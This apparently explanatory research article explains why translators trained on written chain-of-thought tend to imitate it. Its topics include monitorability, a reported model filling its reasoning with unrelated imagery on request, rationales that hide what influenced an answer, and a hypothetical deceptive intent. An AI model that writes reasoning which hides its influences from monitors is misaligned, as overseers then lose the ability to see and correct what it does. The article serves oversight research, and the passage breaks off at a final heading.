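# The circularity of training latent-to-text translators on a model's own chain-of-thought

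## Latent reasoning and the attempt to translate it into text

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors without writing the steps as text. People can read the notes that current models write before they answer, but not the vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Some researchers therefore train a second model, a translator, that takes the vectors as input and produces sentences about them. Training it requires examples of correct sentences, which usually come from written reasoning: reference solutions, the model's own notes, or another model's summary of those notes. A translator trained on these examples may learn to report what the vectors hold, or it may learn only to write what such notes normally contain.

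### Tokens, layers and written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vectors and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. The model uses the top layer's activation at the last position to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

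The number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps of calculation it can do between one token and the next. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 essay on looped models, cites an estimate of about 400 serial operations for one pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. To do a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results as text, which then enters the first layer as input to later passes. This is *written reasoning*, also known as chain-of-thought. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) compares it to writing out the working for a hard math problem, and credits it with most of the gains in AI reasoning of the past two years.

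Written reasoning also lets people watch what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. One reason it gives is that in an ordinary model, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only through a written token, so long reasoning has to pass through the visible text. That alone would not make the text intelligible. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* attributes the intelligibility to training, because learning to predict human language pushes models to use words roughly as people do. Activations in the middle layers are under no such pressure and can take any form that later layers can use.

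### Two ways to reason without writing

A model can reason without writing out its steps by taking its own vectors as input in place of words. Researchers call these vectors *continuous thoughts*, and the best-known systems that use them are Coconut (2024) and CODI (2025). Let h(t) be the top-layer vector at position t. An ordinary model uses h(t) to pick a token, then takes that token's input vector as the next input. A continuous-thought model takes h(t) itself as the next input (CODI first puts it through a small extra network). After several such steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of several thousand numbers can hold much more, possibly including several candidate next steps at once. Both systems rely on written reasoning steps during training but not afterwards.

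A model with *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, still produces tokens but runs the same layers several times before each one. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. Huginn, a research model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, was trained with an average of 32 loops and runs up to 64 in use. Its state after loop i is s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), where R is the looped block of layers, e is the processed input and s(0) is random noise. The loops stay within one token position, so the model need not pass any more information between positions than an ordinary model does.

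A *latent state* is a vector, or a series of vectors, that carries a step of latent reasoning. In Coconut it is the recycled h(t), and in Huginn it is the sequence s(1), s(2), and so on. Latent states are one kind of activation. Much of the work on translators concerns the activations of ordinary models, which present the same difficulty with training data.

### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute of September 2026

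Until 2026, these issues mostly concerned small research models. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its forthcoming model, Astra, with a technique that would make less of the model's reasoning visible. One anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development" said the technique was recurrent depth.

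The reaction was strongly critical. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an outside investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and he said that a lack of written reasoning would have badly undermined that work, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts cited in Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, were less troubled by Astra itself than by the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

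Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He called the reporting confused and said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He acknowledged that written reasoning was getting harder to monitor, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and did not deny using recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra therefore very likely uses some looping, but how many loops it has and how they connect is guesswork.

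Greenblatt pointed out that the figure would also fit a model with an adjustable setting that is currently low but that OpenAI could easily raise. Maarten Baert raised a more technical doubt in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026). In some looped designs, the early loops at one token can read the late-loop results of previous tokens. A hidden chain of calculation can then grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops. OpenAI has not said whether its figure covers one token or a whole response. Baert also gave several models long chains of arithmetic with no written reasoning allowed. Astra could handle chains roughly four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model. The ratio fell to about three on versions designed to block statistical shortcuts. Another outside test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*,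 put Astra's limit at four or five linked facts, against two or three for Sol.

These large jumps do not show which architecture produced them. Reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, as Raschka argued, and a larger model without loops would also get more done per token.

OpenAI's own measurements are stronger evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, acknowledges a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that a monitor reading the written reasoning can infer less about what the model did. Most of the decrease came from shorter notes that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more with no written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold, but warned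 that test questions might have leaked into the training data.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI instructed the models to follow arbitrary rules in that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one trial, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

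OpenAI and its critics still disagree about the cause. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the rise in control. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave three other causes: reasoning now blends into messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, argues that the drop is too large for the general trend to explain and suggests that recurrent depth contributed. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without written steps. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning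 as they scale. The finding does not show that looping caused Astra's decline, but it makes architecture harder to dismiss entirely.

Whichever side is right about Astra, a growing share of the computation happens where nobody can read it. OpenAI has named activation monitoring as one possible substitute for monitoring written reasoning, and Pachocki sees "great value" in combining the two. A translator would be especially convenient for this because a person or an existing monitor could read its output.

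### What a translator takes in and puts out

A translator takes one or more activations and returns text. It is usually a language model, and researchers insert each activation where the model would normally receive a token's vector. Suppose another model answers a question about a train journey after six continuous thoughts, each of which is a vector. The researchers record the six vectors, pass them to the translator, and get back something like "the first leg covers 120 km, which leaves 80 km at the lower speed".

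Researchers can also use cruder tools to read a vector. They can convert it directly into token probabilities, which yields a word or two, or train a classifier to detect a single property chosen in advance. A translator can in principle reveal something that nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce a fluent, specific sentence that is false and looks no different from a true one.

Readability is thus a much weaker standard than faithfulness. A text is *faithful* if it correctly reports the computation that produced the answer. In the train example, the model might have split the journey into legs, or it might have recognised a stock problem and recalled the usual answer. The sentence about 120 km is equally readable and its arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it describes what happened only in the first. A translation can also correctly report that the latent state contains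 the number 120 and still be unfaithful, because that number may play no part in the answer.

Written reasoning can fail in this way. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a deliberate change to Astra's situation shifted its answers, but the rationale in its notes, though readable, looked independent of the change. A monitor that saw only the notes would have had trouble detecting the influence.

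A latent-to-text translator can't learn to be faithful from correct examples, because no corpus pairs latent states with correct English. A system that translates French into English can learn from sentence pairs, such as the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, that were translated by people who knew both languages. Researchers can record millions of latent states in an afternoon, but nobody can read them, so nobody can write the matching English or check a sentence that someone else proposes. More annotators would not help, because an expert can't read a list of 4,000 numbers any better than a novice can.

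Written reasoning is a convenient training target because it is abundant, concerns the same problems, and comes in steps that can be lined up with a series of latent states. But using it makes the method circular. Researchers want a translator because written reasoning may omit or misstate what the model computes, or may not exist at all, yet they train the translator to reproduce written reasoning and commonly score it by how closely it matches more of the same. The translator may learn to read the latent state where the written steps agree with the hidden computation, but where they disagree, training penalises a faithful report and rewards repeating the written version's omissions and inventions. A translator could score well while ignoring most of the latent state and writing a plausible solution to the problem. A high score against written reasoning therefore cannot rule out *imitation*,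 in which the translator produces the text that a chain-of-thought would contain, whatever the latent state holds.

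## How written reasoning is turned into training labels for a translator

A translator learns from latent states paired with text. Training works in much the same way across systems, but the systems differ in who or what wrote the text and when, which affects how closely the text can relate to its paired state.

### From a latent state to a training pair

Researchers first run the reasoning model on many questions and record the vectors it produces in place of written steps. They then attach a *label* to each vector, or to a whole series of vectors, which is the text they want the translator to produce.

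Researchers feed a latent state to the translator by putting a placeholder token in its prompt and replacing the token's vector with the state. If the two models use vectors of different lengths, a small extra layer converts the state to the length the translator uses.

The translator then predicts the label one token at a time. Let z be the latent state, q the question, y(1) to y(T) the tokens of the label, and φ the translator's weights. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the label:

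L(φ) = −Σ log p(y(t) | z, q, y(1), …, y(t−1); φ), summed over t = 1 to T

If the translator gives a label token a probability of 90%, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At 1%, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts φ to lower the average loss over all pairs. The formula has no term for what the reasoning model did with z, so the loss rewards only agreement with the label.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, work through a typical problem. It starts with 120 watermelons, takes away 30% of them and then three quarters of the rest, and asks how many are left. The written solution has four steps:

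- 0.3 × 120 = 36
- 120 − 36 = 84
- 3/4 × 84 = 63
- 84 − 63 = 21

During training, the translator receives the label's correct earlier tokens at each position instead of its own guesses, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. When it predicts the 84 in the second equation, its input already contains "120 − 36 =", so it can do the subtraction without z.

Some designers include the question q in the translator's input, and the translator can then often write a likely solution without using the latent state z. Others withhold q, so the translator has to get the opening "0.3 × 120" from z, since nothing else in its input mentions watermelons or percentages.

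The standard dataset for this work is GSM8k-Aug, which supplied the arithmetic training data for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT. It expands about 8,500 school problems to roughly 385,000 by paraphrasing them, changing the numbers and generating new ones with GPT-4. Its solutions contain only equations, because the explanatory sentences were removed. A language model therefore wrote most of the reference solutions, and none of them includes a reason for choosing one operation over another.

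### The written step that a latent state replaced

Coconut's training method suggests a way to pair states with text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) first trained GPT-2 on questions with complete written solutions. They then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting from the beginning, and computed the loss at each stage only on the remaining text. For arithmetic, they used two thoughts per step and three such stages.

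In the watermelon problem, the first stage replaces "0.3 × 120 = 36" with two thoughts, and the model has to produce the other three equations and the answer. By the third stage, six thoughts have replaced three equations, and "84 − 63 = 21" is the only equation left. A final stage keeps the six thoughts and removes all remaining steps, so no thoughts replace the fourth equation.

A researcher can now label the first two thoughts "0.3 × 120 = 36", the next two "120 − 36 = 84", and so on, but these labels are guesses based on position. Coconut's loss does not require the thoughts to hold those equations. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage k as −log p(S(k+1…M) | h(k), x), where x is the question, h(k) is the latent state and S(k+1…M) is the text of every step after the k-th, so the removed steps do not appear in it. Hao and colleagues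 also say that the objective encourages a thought to help predict future reasoning, not to compress the step it replaced. The first two thoughts might hold 36, or they might already hold 84, or something with no counterpart in the written solution.

The guess has some basis, because the written steps clearly shape the thoughts. Hao and colleagues found that the thoughts improved accuracy on GSM8k only when training started from written reasoning. The staged version scored 34.1%. When they skipped the stages and trained the model directly on questions and answers with thoughts in between, it scored 14.4%, below the 16.5% of a model with no reasoning steps at all.

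*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests a variant of Coconut that uses the removed step as an explicit target. The variant applies the model's own output layer to each thought and adds a loss term for the step that the thought replaced. This requires no separate translator, but a single readout gives only one token. In 3,000 sampled training questions, 17% of the step targets had the same first token as another concept in the same question, so even a perfect readout would sometimes be ambiguous.

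The fullest example of a translator trained on replaced text is Heima, a system that answers questions about images, described by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*. Its training data has 100,000 image-question pairs, with written reasoning in three parts: a summary of the task, a caption for the image, and the reasoning itself. The researchers first trained the model on the full text. They then replaced each part with a single "thinking token", one part at a time in that order, and finished with some extra training on all three tokens together. The latent state is the top-layer activation at a token's position, which varies with the image and the question even though the token for each part stays the same.

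Next they froze the reasoning model and trained three translators, one for each part, each starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each translator receives the latent state, the question and a request to explain the thinking behind the token, but not the image. Its label is the text that the thinking token replaced. Because the reasoning model is frozen, training the translator cannot alter the states it is supposed to describe.

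On 4,300 held-out examples, GPT-4o rated the similarity between the translations and the original text at 4.1 out of 5 for summaries, 3.2 for reasoning and 2.7 for captions. Shen and colleagues attribute the high score for summaries to the fact that a summary depends mainly on the question, which the translator also receives. The captions are better evidence of what the latent state carries. In one example, the translator described a sleek sports car with a black exterior, although the question mentioned only a car, so some information about the image probably did pass through the latent state. But captions also got the lowest scores. In a revised version accepted at ICML 2026, Shen and colleagues rename the translator an "adaptive interpreter" and conclude that the information gap is minimal. That conclusion is about how much of the original text the interpreter can rebuild, and the original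 text may differ from what the model computed once thinking tokens had replaced it.

### A teacher's solution

CODI also uses written solutions, but it never assigns a step to a thought. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model to do two tasks. As the teacher, it reads the question and the reference solution and learns to write both the solution and the answer. As the student, it reads only the question, produces six continuous thoughts, and learns to write the answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

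L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(distillation)

The distillation part connects the two tasks. It compares the teacher's and the student's activations at the colon in "The answer is:" and penalises the average absolute difference across all layers. This penalty adjusts only the student's activations. The teacher's activation at the colon reflects the written solution that precedes it, and the student must produce a similar activation using its six thoughts.

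In the watermelon problem, the teacher would read only the first three equations. CODI leaves out the final step because the teacher could otherwise copy 21 from it, and the activation at the colon would then carry little of the reasoning. The student's thoughts have to lead to the same activation at the colon, but the loss doesn't constrain what each thought contributes. The value 84 could be encoded in the second thought, spread over four of them, or not appear at all.

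Anyone who trains a translator on CODI's states has to invent the pairing between states and text. They could spread the equations over the six thoughts by some rule, or label the whole series with the whole solution. The second choice is safer, but the resulting translator cannot be used to tell which thought corresponds to which step. Shen and colleagues regard the lack of exact targets for each thought as an advantage because it makes the model less prone to memorising patterns. It also means that CODI's training provides no evidence for any particular label.

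### A decoder trained together with the reasoner

SIM-CoT trains each latent state to match its label, which removes the need to guess which label fits. Wei and colleagues designed it mainly to stabilize training. When they increased the number of latents in Coconut from four to five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed models, the latents had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with hardly any operators such as plus or minus. SIM-CoT therefore adds a decoder that is trained to write the k-th step of the reference solution from the k-th latent state, without seeing the question.

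The decoder's loss is the one given above without q, summed over all the latent states. The reasoning model keeps its own loss on the final answer, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two. Unlike Heima's, this reasoning model is not frozen, so the error signal passes back through the decoder and the latent states into the weights that produced them. Training can therefore lower the decoder's loss either by improving how the decoder reads the latent states or by making the latent states easier to decode. *SIM-CoT* counts this as a benefit because it forces the latent states to encode separate steps. Training GPT-2 this way on top of Coconut raised its accuracy on GSM8k-Aug from 36.6% to 44.8%.

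After training, the reasoning model works without the decoder, but researchers can reattach it to read the latents. For the watermelon problem, the decoder produced the four reference equations in order. Since the decoder had no access to the question, this is good evidence that the latents contained enough information to derive those equations. It is weaker evidence about how the model found the answer, because training put the equations there and the model can attend to both the question and the latents when it writes its answer. The model could carry "3/4 × 84 = 63" in a vector so that the decoder can reproduce it, and compute 21 another way.

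The number of latents is also fixed in advance, while problems vary in length. Once the model reaches the answer, the remaining latents repeat it, and Wei and colleagues omit these repeats from their illustrations.

The choice of decoder also affects the reasoning model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the reasoner, adding a decoder of the same size to CODI raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%. A 3-billion-parameter decoder lowered it to 50.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter one to 50.0%. The reasoner's states change with the decoder, so these results don't compare how well decoders of different sizes translate the same states.

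*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses CODI as its example of weak supervision and SIM-CoT as its example of strong supervision, because only SIM-CoT supervises each latent individually. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws a related distinction between training latents to predict the rest of a written solution, as Coconut does, and training them to remain decodable into language. Both are ways of getting a model to reason well without writing out its reasoning, and readable output is partly a by-product.

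Several 2026 systems are similar to SIM-CoT. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate decoder and trains one model both to reason in latent states and to translate them. In this system, called SELR, the model produces its thoughts and an answer, then receives the thoughts again, without the question or image, and is instructed to write out the reasoning they encode. For arithmetic, training begins with one thought per written step, and the model decodes each thought into its step. Training then switches to a fixed number of thoughts, and the model decodes the whole solution from all of them together. One thought per step can't be kept for new problems, because the number of steps in a reference solution isn't known. Zhao and colleagues tried to train the model to stop by itself but found this very hard, so they also fix the number of thoughts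 when the model is used.

The question is withheld from the translator so that the thoughts have to carry everything needed for the solution. This prevents the easiest kind of guessing, which is to work out the reasoning from the question. But when the model and translator are trained jointly, the model can copy the question's numbers into its thoughts purely to help the translation.

*CoLT* (2026), a system for models that handle images and text, pairs each latent thought with the *following* written step. Its decoder writes step k+1 from thought k, which is closer to what Coconut's loss trained its thoughts to do. *CoLT* also adds a constraint in the other direction, in which the decoder reads earlier written steps and must produce a vector close to the model's own latent thought. The earlier and following written steps therefore both shape the latent states. For the watermelon problem,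 *CoLT* would label the first thought "120 − 36 = 84", while SIM-CoT would label it "0.3 × 120 = 36", and either system can train the thought to fit its own label.

### Text from a separate run

Researchers who cannot or do not want to retrain the reasoning model can have it solve the same problem again in writing and use the written solution as the label. Coconut makes this easy because the same weights can work with any number of latent thoughts, including none. CODI's teacher task also trains the model to write solutions.

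The label is then the model's own text, but it comes from a different computation. Suppose that on the second run the model writes "70% of 120 is 84. A quarter of 84 is 21." This is correct and reaches the same answer in two steps instead of four. The researchers need a rule for matching the two steps to four latent states, such as assigning each step to half of the states. The table shows the resulting labels next to those from the reference solution. Each row in the Coconut column stands for a pair of thoughts.

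| Latent state | Replaced step (Coconut) | Jointly trained decoder (SIM-CoT) | Separate written run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 × 120 = 36 | 0.3 × 120 = 36 | 70% of 120 is 84 |
| Second | 120 − 36 = 84 | 120 − 36 = 84 | 70% of 120 is 84 |
| Third | 3/4 × 84 = 63 | 3/4 × 84 = 63 | A quarter of 84 is 21 |
| Fourth | None: no thoughts replace 84 − 63 = 21 | 84 − 63 = 21 | A quarter of 84 is 21 |

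If the latent run computed 36 and 63, the labels from the written run train the translator to omit them. Discarding written runs with wrong answers would not help, since this run's answer is right. Sampling several written runs would produce several labels for the same state, and the researchers would have no way to choose among them.

The two runs can also differ in accuracy. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about chains of made-up categories, and replaced varying numbers of its written reasoning steps with latent thoughts. As they replaced more steps, the model invented fewer links between categories and gave more correct answers. Labels from the fully written run would therefore include mistakes that the latent run probably did not make.

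### Accounts written afterwards and summaries by another model

A model can also write its explanation after the latent run, while the latent states are still in its context. In principle, the explanation can then draw on the states themselves, which a reference solution or a separate run cannot do. But the model has also just produced an answer, and it can work backwards from "21" to a plausible derivation without using the states. Its training on human text gives it plenty of practice at writing such derivations but none at describing its own vectors. The text alone doesn't show whether the model used the states or worked backwards from the answer.

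Hao and colleagues did something similar when they interrupted Coconut after one or more thoughts and had it write the rest of the solution in words. The resulting text is useful because it shows where the thoughts were leading, but as a label for those thoughts it would describe the next steps rather than the ones already taken.

The remaining option is to have another model write the label, which may be the only practical way to get step-by-step solutions when a dataset has none. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model in the Coconut style on multiple-choice exam questions and on questions that require combining facts from several texts. They used GPT-4o to write up to six steps of reasoning for each question as training data. The same chains could serve as a translator's labels, but they would record GPT-4o's explanation of the question, written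 without access to the Llama model's latent states.

A summary would be one step further removed, because the summarising model condenses what the first model wrote, or the text around a recorded activation. It can't restore anything the original left out, and it may add connections that the original didn't contain. But summaries are short, uniform in style and available for any text, so some researchers use them for a *warm start*, a first round of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

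### Why loops do not line up with steps

All of these labels are harder to use with recurrent-depth models like Huginn, because their loops don't replace written steps. In Coconut, a continuous thought occupies a position in the sequence where a written step used to be. A loop in Huginn has no position of its own, and every token goes through the same loops, whether it belongs to the question, a written step or the answer. Ordinary training only optimizes the last loop's output for predicting the next token.

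The number of latent states also doesn't match the number of written steps. If the equation "120 − 36 = 84" takes five tokens and the model runs 32 loops for each, writing it involves 160 latent states. Raising the setting to 64 loops doubles the number of states without changing the equation. If the model answers immediately, it has to do all four steps in the loops at the question's tokens and the token before the answer. One loop may complete several steps, a single step may take ten loops, and some loops may only refine an earlier result. Because Huginn's starting state is random, the early states can also differ between two runs on the same question while the label stays the same.

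If a looped model still writes out its reasoning, the text from the same run is another possible label for its states. Using it avoids pairing a state from one computation with text from another. But the text near a state may have little to do with what the loops were computing. In OpenAI's trial with Astra, for example, this method would have labelled the states with text about the sunlit desk and the ceramic mug.

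Designers can build a pairing between latent vectors and written steps into a looped model. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with a system called LOTUS, which has a block of several latent vectors for each written step and updates all the blocks in parallel as it loops. Training then makes the model's own output layer produce the text of each step from its block. A variant uses a separate decoder modelled on SIM-CoT's, which worked better when it read the blocks during successive loops than when it read them all after the last one. Even in LOTUS, each written step corresponds to a block of positions reserved for it before training, rather than to a loop. Huginn has no such blocks, so a researcher who wants to label its loops has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

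## Why imitating the written reasoning is the best way to fit such labels

Even if researchers solved the matching problem and knew which written step belonged to each latent state, training on those pairs would still favour imitation. A short argument from information theory makes the reasons precise. The argument describes an ideal translator with unlimited data and computing power, and some objections to it start from the fact that both are limited in practice.

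### What the loss rewards

Let X be the question, Z the latent state and S the label. The same question and state can occur with different labels, for instance because a model that samples its words will not always write the same solution. Let p(S | Z, X) be the true frequency of each label for a given state and question, and let q(S | Z, X) be the probability that the translator gives it. The average loss then has two parts:

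average loss = H(S | Z, X) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the label is given both the question and the state, and no translator can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the translator's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this identity to analyse probes, which are models trained to detect a property such as a word's part of speech in a network's vectors. For a translator, the identity means that the best possible output is an accurate forecast of the label, so the output is only as faithful as the labels are.

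The value of the latent state for this forecast is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(S; Z | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | Z, X)

Suppose a reader knows the question and has to guess the label. The conditional mutual information is the average drop in the reader's loss when they also see the latent state. If it is zero, the state does not help anyone who already has the question guess the label.

Once the question is known, the latent state gives no further information about two of the common kinds of label. When a dataset has one reference solution per question, the question alone determines the label. When the label comes from a separate written run, it varies independently of the latent run. Suppose the model writes the four-step solution to the watermelon problem 60% of the time and the two-step solution 40% of the time, and that the latent runs also vary, as they can in Huginn, so that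 some pass through 36 and others do not. Because the written route is sampled independently, every latent state is paired with the same 60–40 mixture of labels. Even a translator that could identify the latent route perfectly would minimise its loss by assigning 60% probability to the four-step solution and 40% to the two-step solution every time.

Withholding the question makes the state useful again, but only as a source of information about the question. If S is independent of Z given X, the best translator without access to X is

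p(S | Z) = Σ p(S | x) p(x | Z), summed over all possible questions x

The translator infers from the state which question the model was probably answering, then writes a typical solution to that question. This is close to *text inversion*, in which a translator recovers the input text near an activation and the result is mistaken for a reading of the model's thinking.

The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* shows why that could matter for safety. It describes an earlier experiment in which one artificial agent saw two pictures of birds, one of them starred, and sent a vector to a second agent that saw the same pictures without the star. Researchers trained a classifier to recover from the vector which picture had the star. This works when the message is about the context. But suppose a user asks a model for secure code, and the model's state amounts to an intention to write the code faithfully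 in one run and to deceive the user in another. A translator trained to recover the context would return the user's request both times.

### Whether reading the state is easier than solving the problem

A conditional mutual information of zero does not by itself show that a label is unfaithful. Continuous-thought models such as Coconut do not sample anything during their latent steps, so the question and the model's weights completely determine the latent state. I(S; Z | X) is therefore zero for any label, including a perfectly faithful one, because someone with unlimited computing power could rerun the model on the question and obtain the state. Pimentel and colleagues proved an equivalent result for BERT, an early language model, whose vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They suggested that researchers study "ease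 of extraction" instead.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits this purpose. In their example, someone intercepts a coded message. In the classical theory, the message contains full information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader who can't break it learns nothing. They define uncertainty relative to a class V of permitted predictors, as the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach. Usable information is the drop in that loss when the predictor receives an extra input. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the idea to cases where some information is already available. Researchers train one predictor on the baseline input with zeros in place of the vector,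 train another on the baseline input plus the vector, and compare the losses.

When the question is the baseline, the first serious reply to the argument for imitation is that the reasoning model has already worked on the problem. A translator of limited ability might read 84 from the latent state more easily than it could do the subtraction.

How much reading the state helps the translator depends on how hard the problem is for it. An 8-billion-parameter language model can solve most school arithmetic by itself, so it gains little from the state. If the reasoning model is much stronger than the translator, the state may be the only practical source for the intermediate results. Even then, the translator may not learn to use it. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. In theory, BERT's vectors should never be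 less informative, but they predicted parts of speech better in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set. Translators for ordinary activations may have a similar problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports results consistent with translators drawing on their own knowledge instead of the activations.

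The reply is also limited because it shows only that training encourages the translator to read whatever helps predict the label. If the label contains 84 and the state holds 84, reading it lowers the loss. But the state may also show that the model recognised a stock problem and recalled the answer. If the labels never mention such things, mentioning them raises the loss, however easy they are to read.

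### States trained to hold the written step

The reply is different for *CoLT* and for SIM-CoT, from Wei and colleagues, because training on the decoder's errors also changes the latent states. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this training creates usable information about the label in the state. So when such a decoder writes "120 − 36 = 84", the state very probably does encode that equation, and the decoder isn't merely guessing.

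But the same procedure would put almost any text into the states. If the labels systematically left something out, the states would encode the incomplete version, and whatever was left out could still affect the answer by another route. To find out whether the model relies on the encoded step, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

### A hint that the text admits one time in four

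Training is more promising when the label comes from the same run as the state, because the text can then depend on what the state contains. An invented example shows what the loss does even in this better case.

In a hypothetical multiple-choice test, every question comes with a hint pointing to one of the options. The model relies on the hint for half of the questions and works out the answer properly for the rest. The latent state shows which happened, and the translator can read this perfectly. The written reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of the cases where the model relied on it, and never in the others. Researchers measure a real counterpart of this percentage, called hint verbalization. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines it as the share of explanations that name the hint as a reason, among questions where adding the hint changes the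 model's answer to the hinted option.

Let r be the probability with which the translator reports the hint when the model relied on it. Ignoring the rest of the wording, the average loss in these cases is

L(r) = −0.25 ln r − 0.75 ln(1 − r)

The loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is lowest at r = 0.25.

| Probability of reporting the hint | Average loss (nats per case) |
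|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 3.46 |

The translator that almost always reports the hint is the faithful one, but its loss is about six times as high as that of the translator that reports it a quarter of the time. The second translator can detect from the state that the model used the hint, but it has also learned to predict that the label will probably not mention it. More training data would only bring r closer to 0.25.

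The translator's probabilities still show whether the model relied on the hint. The translator has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint when the model relied on it and a 0% chance when the model did not, so a researcher who flagged every case above, say, 10% would catch every use of the hint without a false alarm. A researcher who reads only one translation will usually miss that the model used the hint. If the translator samples its wording, it mentions the hint in a quarter of these cases, and if it always chooses the more probable option, it never does. Sampling sixteen translations would produce at least one mention in 99% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, since 1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 0.99.

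That figure assumes an independent 25% chance in each sample. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested repeated sampling on written reasoning, with 128 samples per question, and found that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, reached a score of nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples hardly helped. The paper concludes that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The two kinds of hint that barely benefited are the greater worry for a translator, because if the labels almost never mention something, training has almost no examples that connect it to the state.

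The training signal, measured as conditional mutual information, shrinks quickly as the written reasoning mentions the hint less often. If the reasoning always mentioned the hint, seeing the state would lower the loss by 0.69 nats per case, averaged over both halves of the test. The reduction is about 0.10 nats at a mention rate of 25%, about 0.003 at 1%, and zero if the reasoning never mentions the hint. In that last case, the best translator assigns zero probability to a mention in both halves, so no threshold or amount of sampling can separate them. The state still holds the same information, but training on these labels doesn't reward the translator for reporting it.

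The signal comes from the difference between the two rates, so frequent mentions would not be enough either. If the model also mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had worked out the answer properly, perhaps to note that the hint agreed with its answer, the translator's probability would again be the same for both kinds of case.

### Carrying the one

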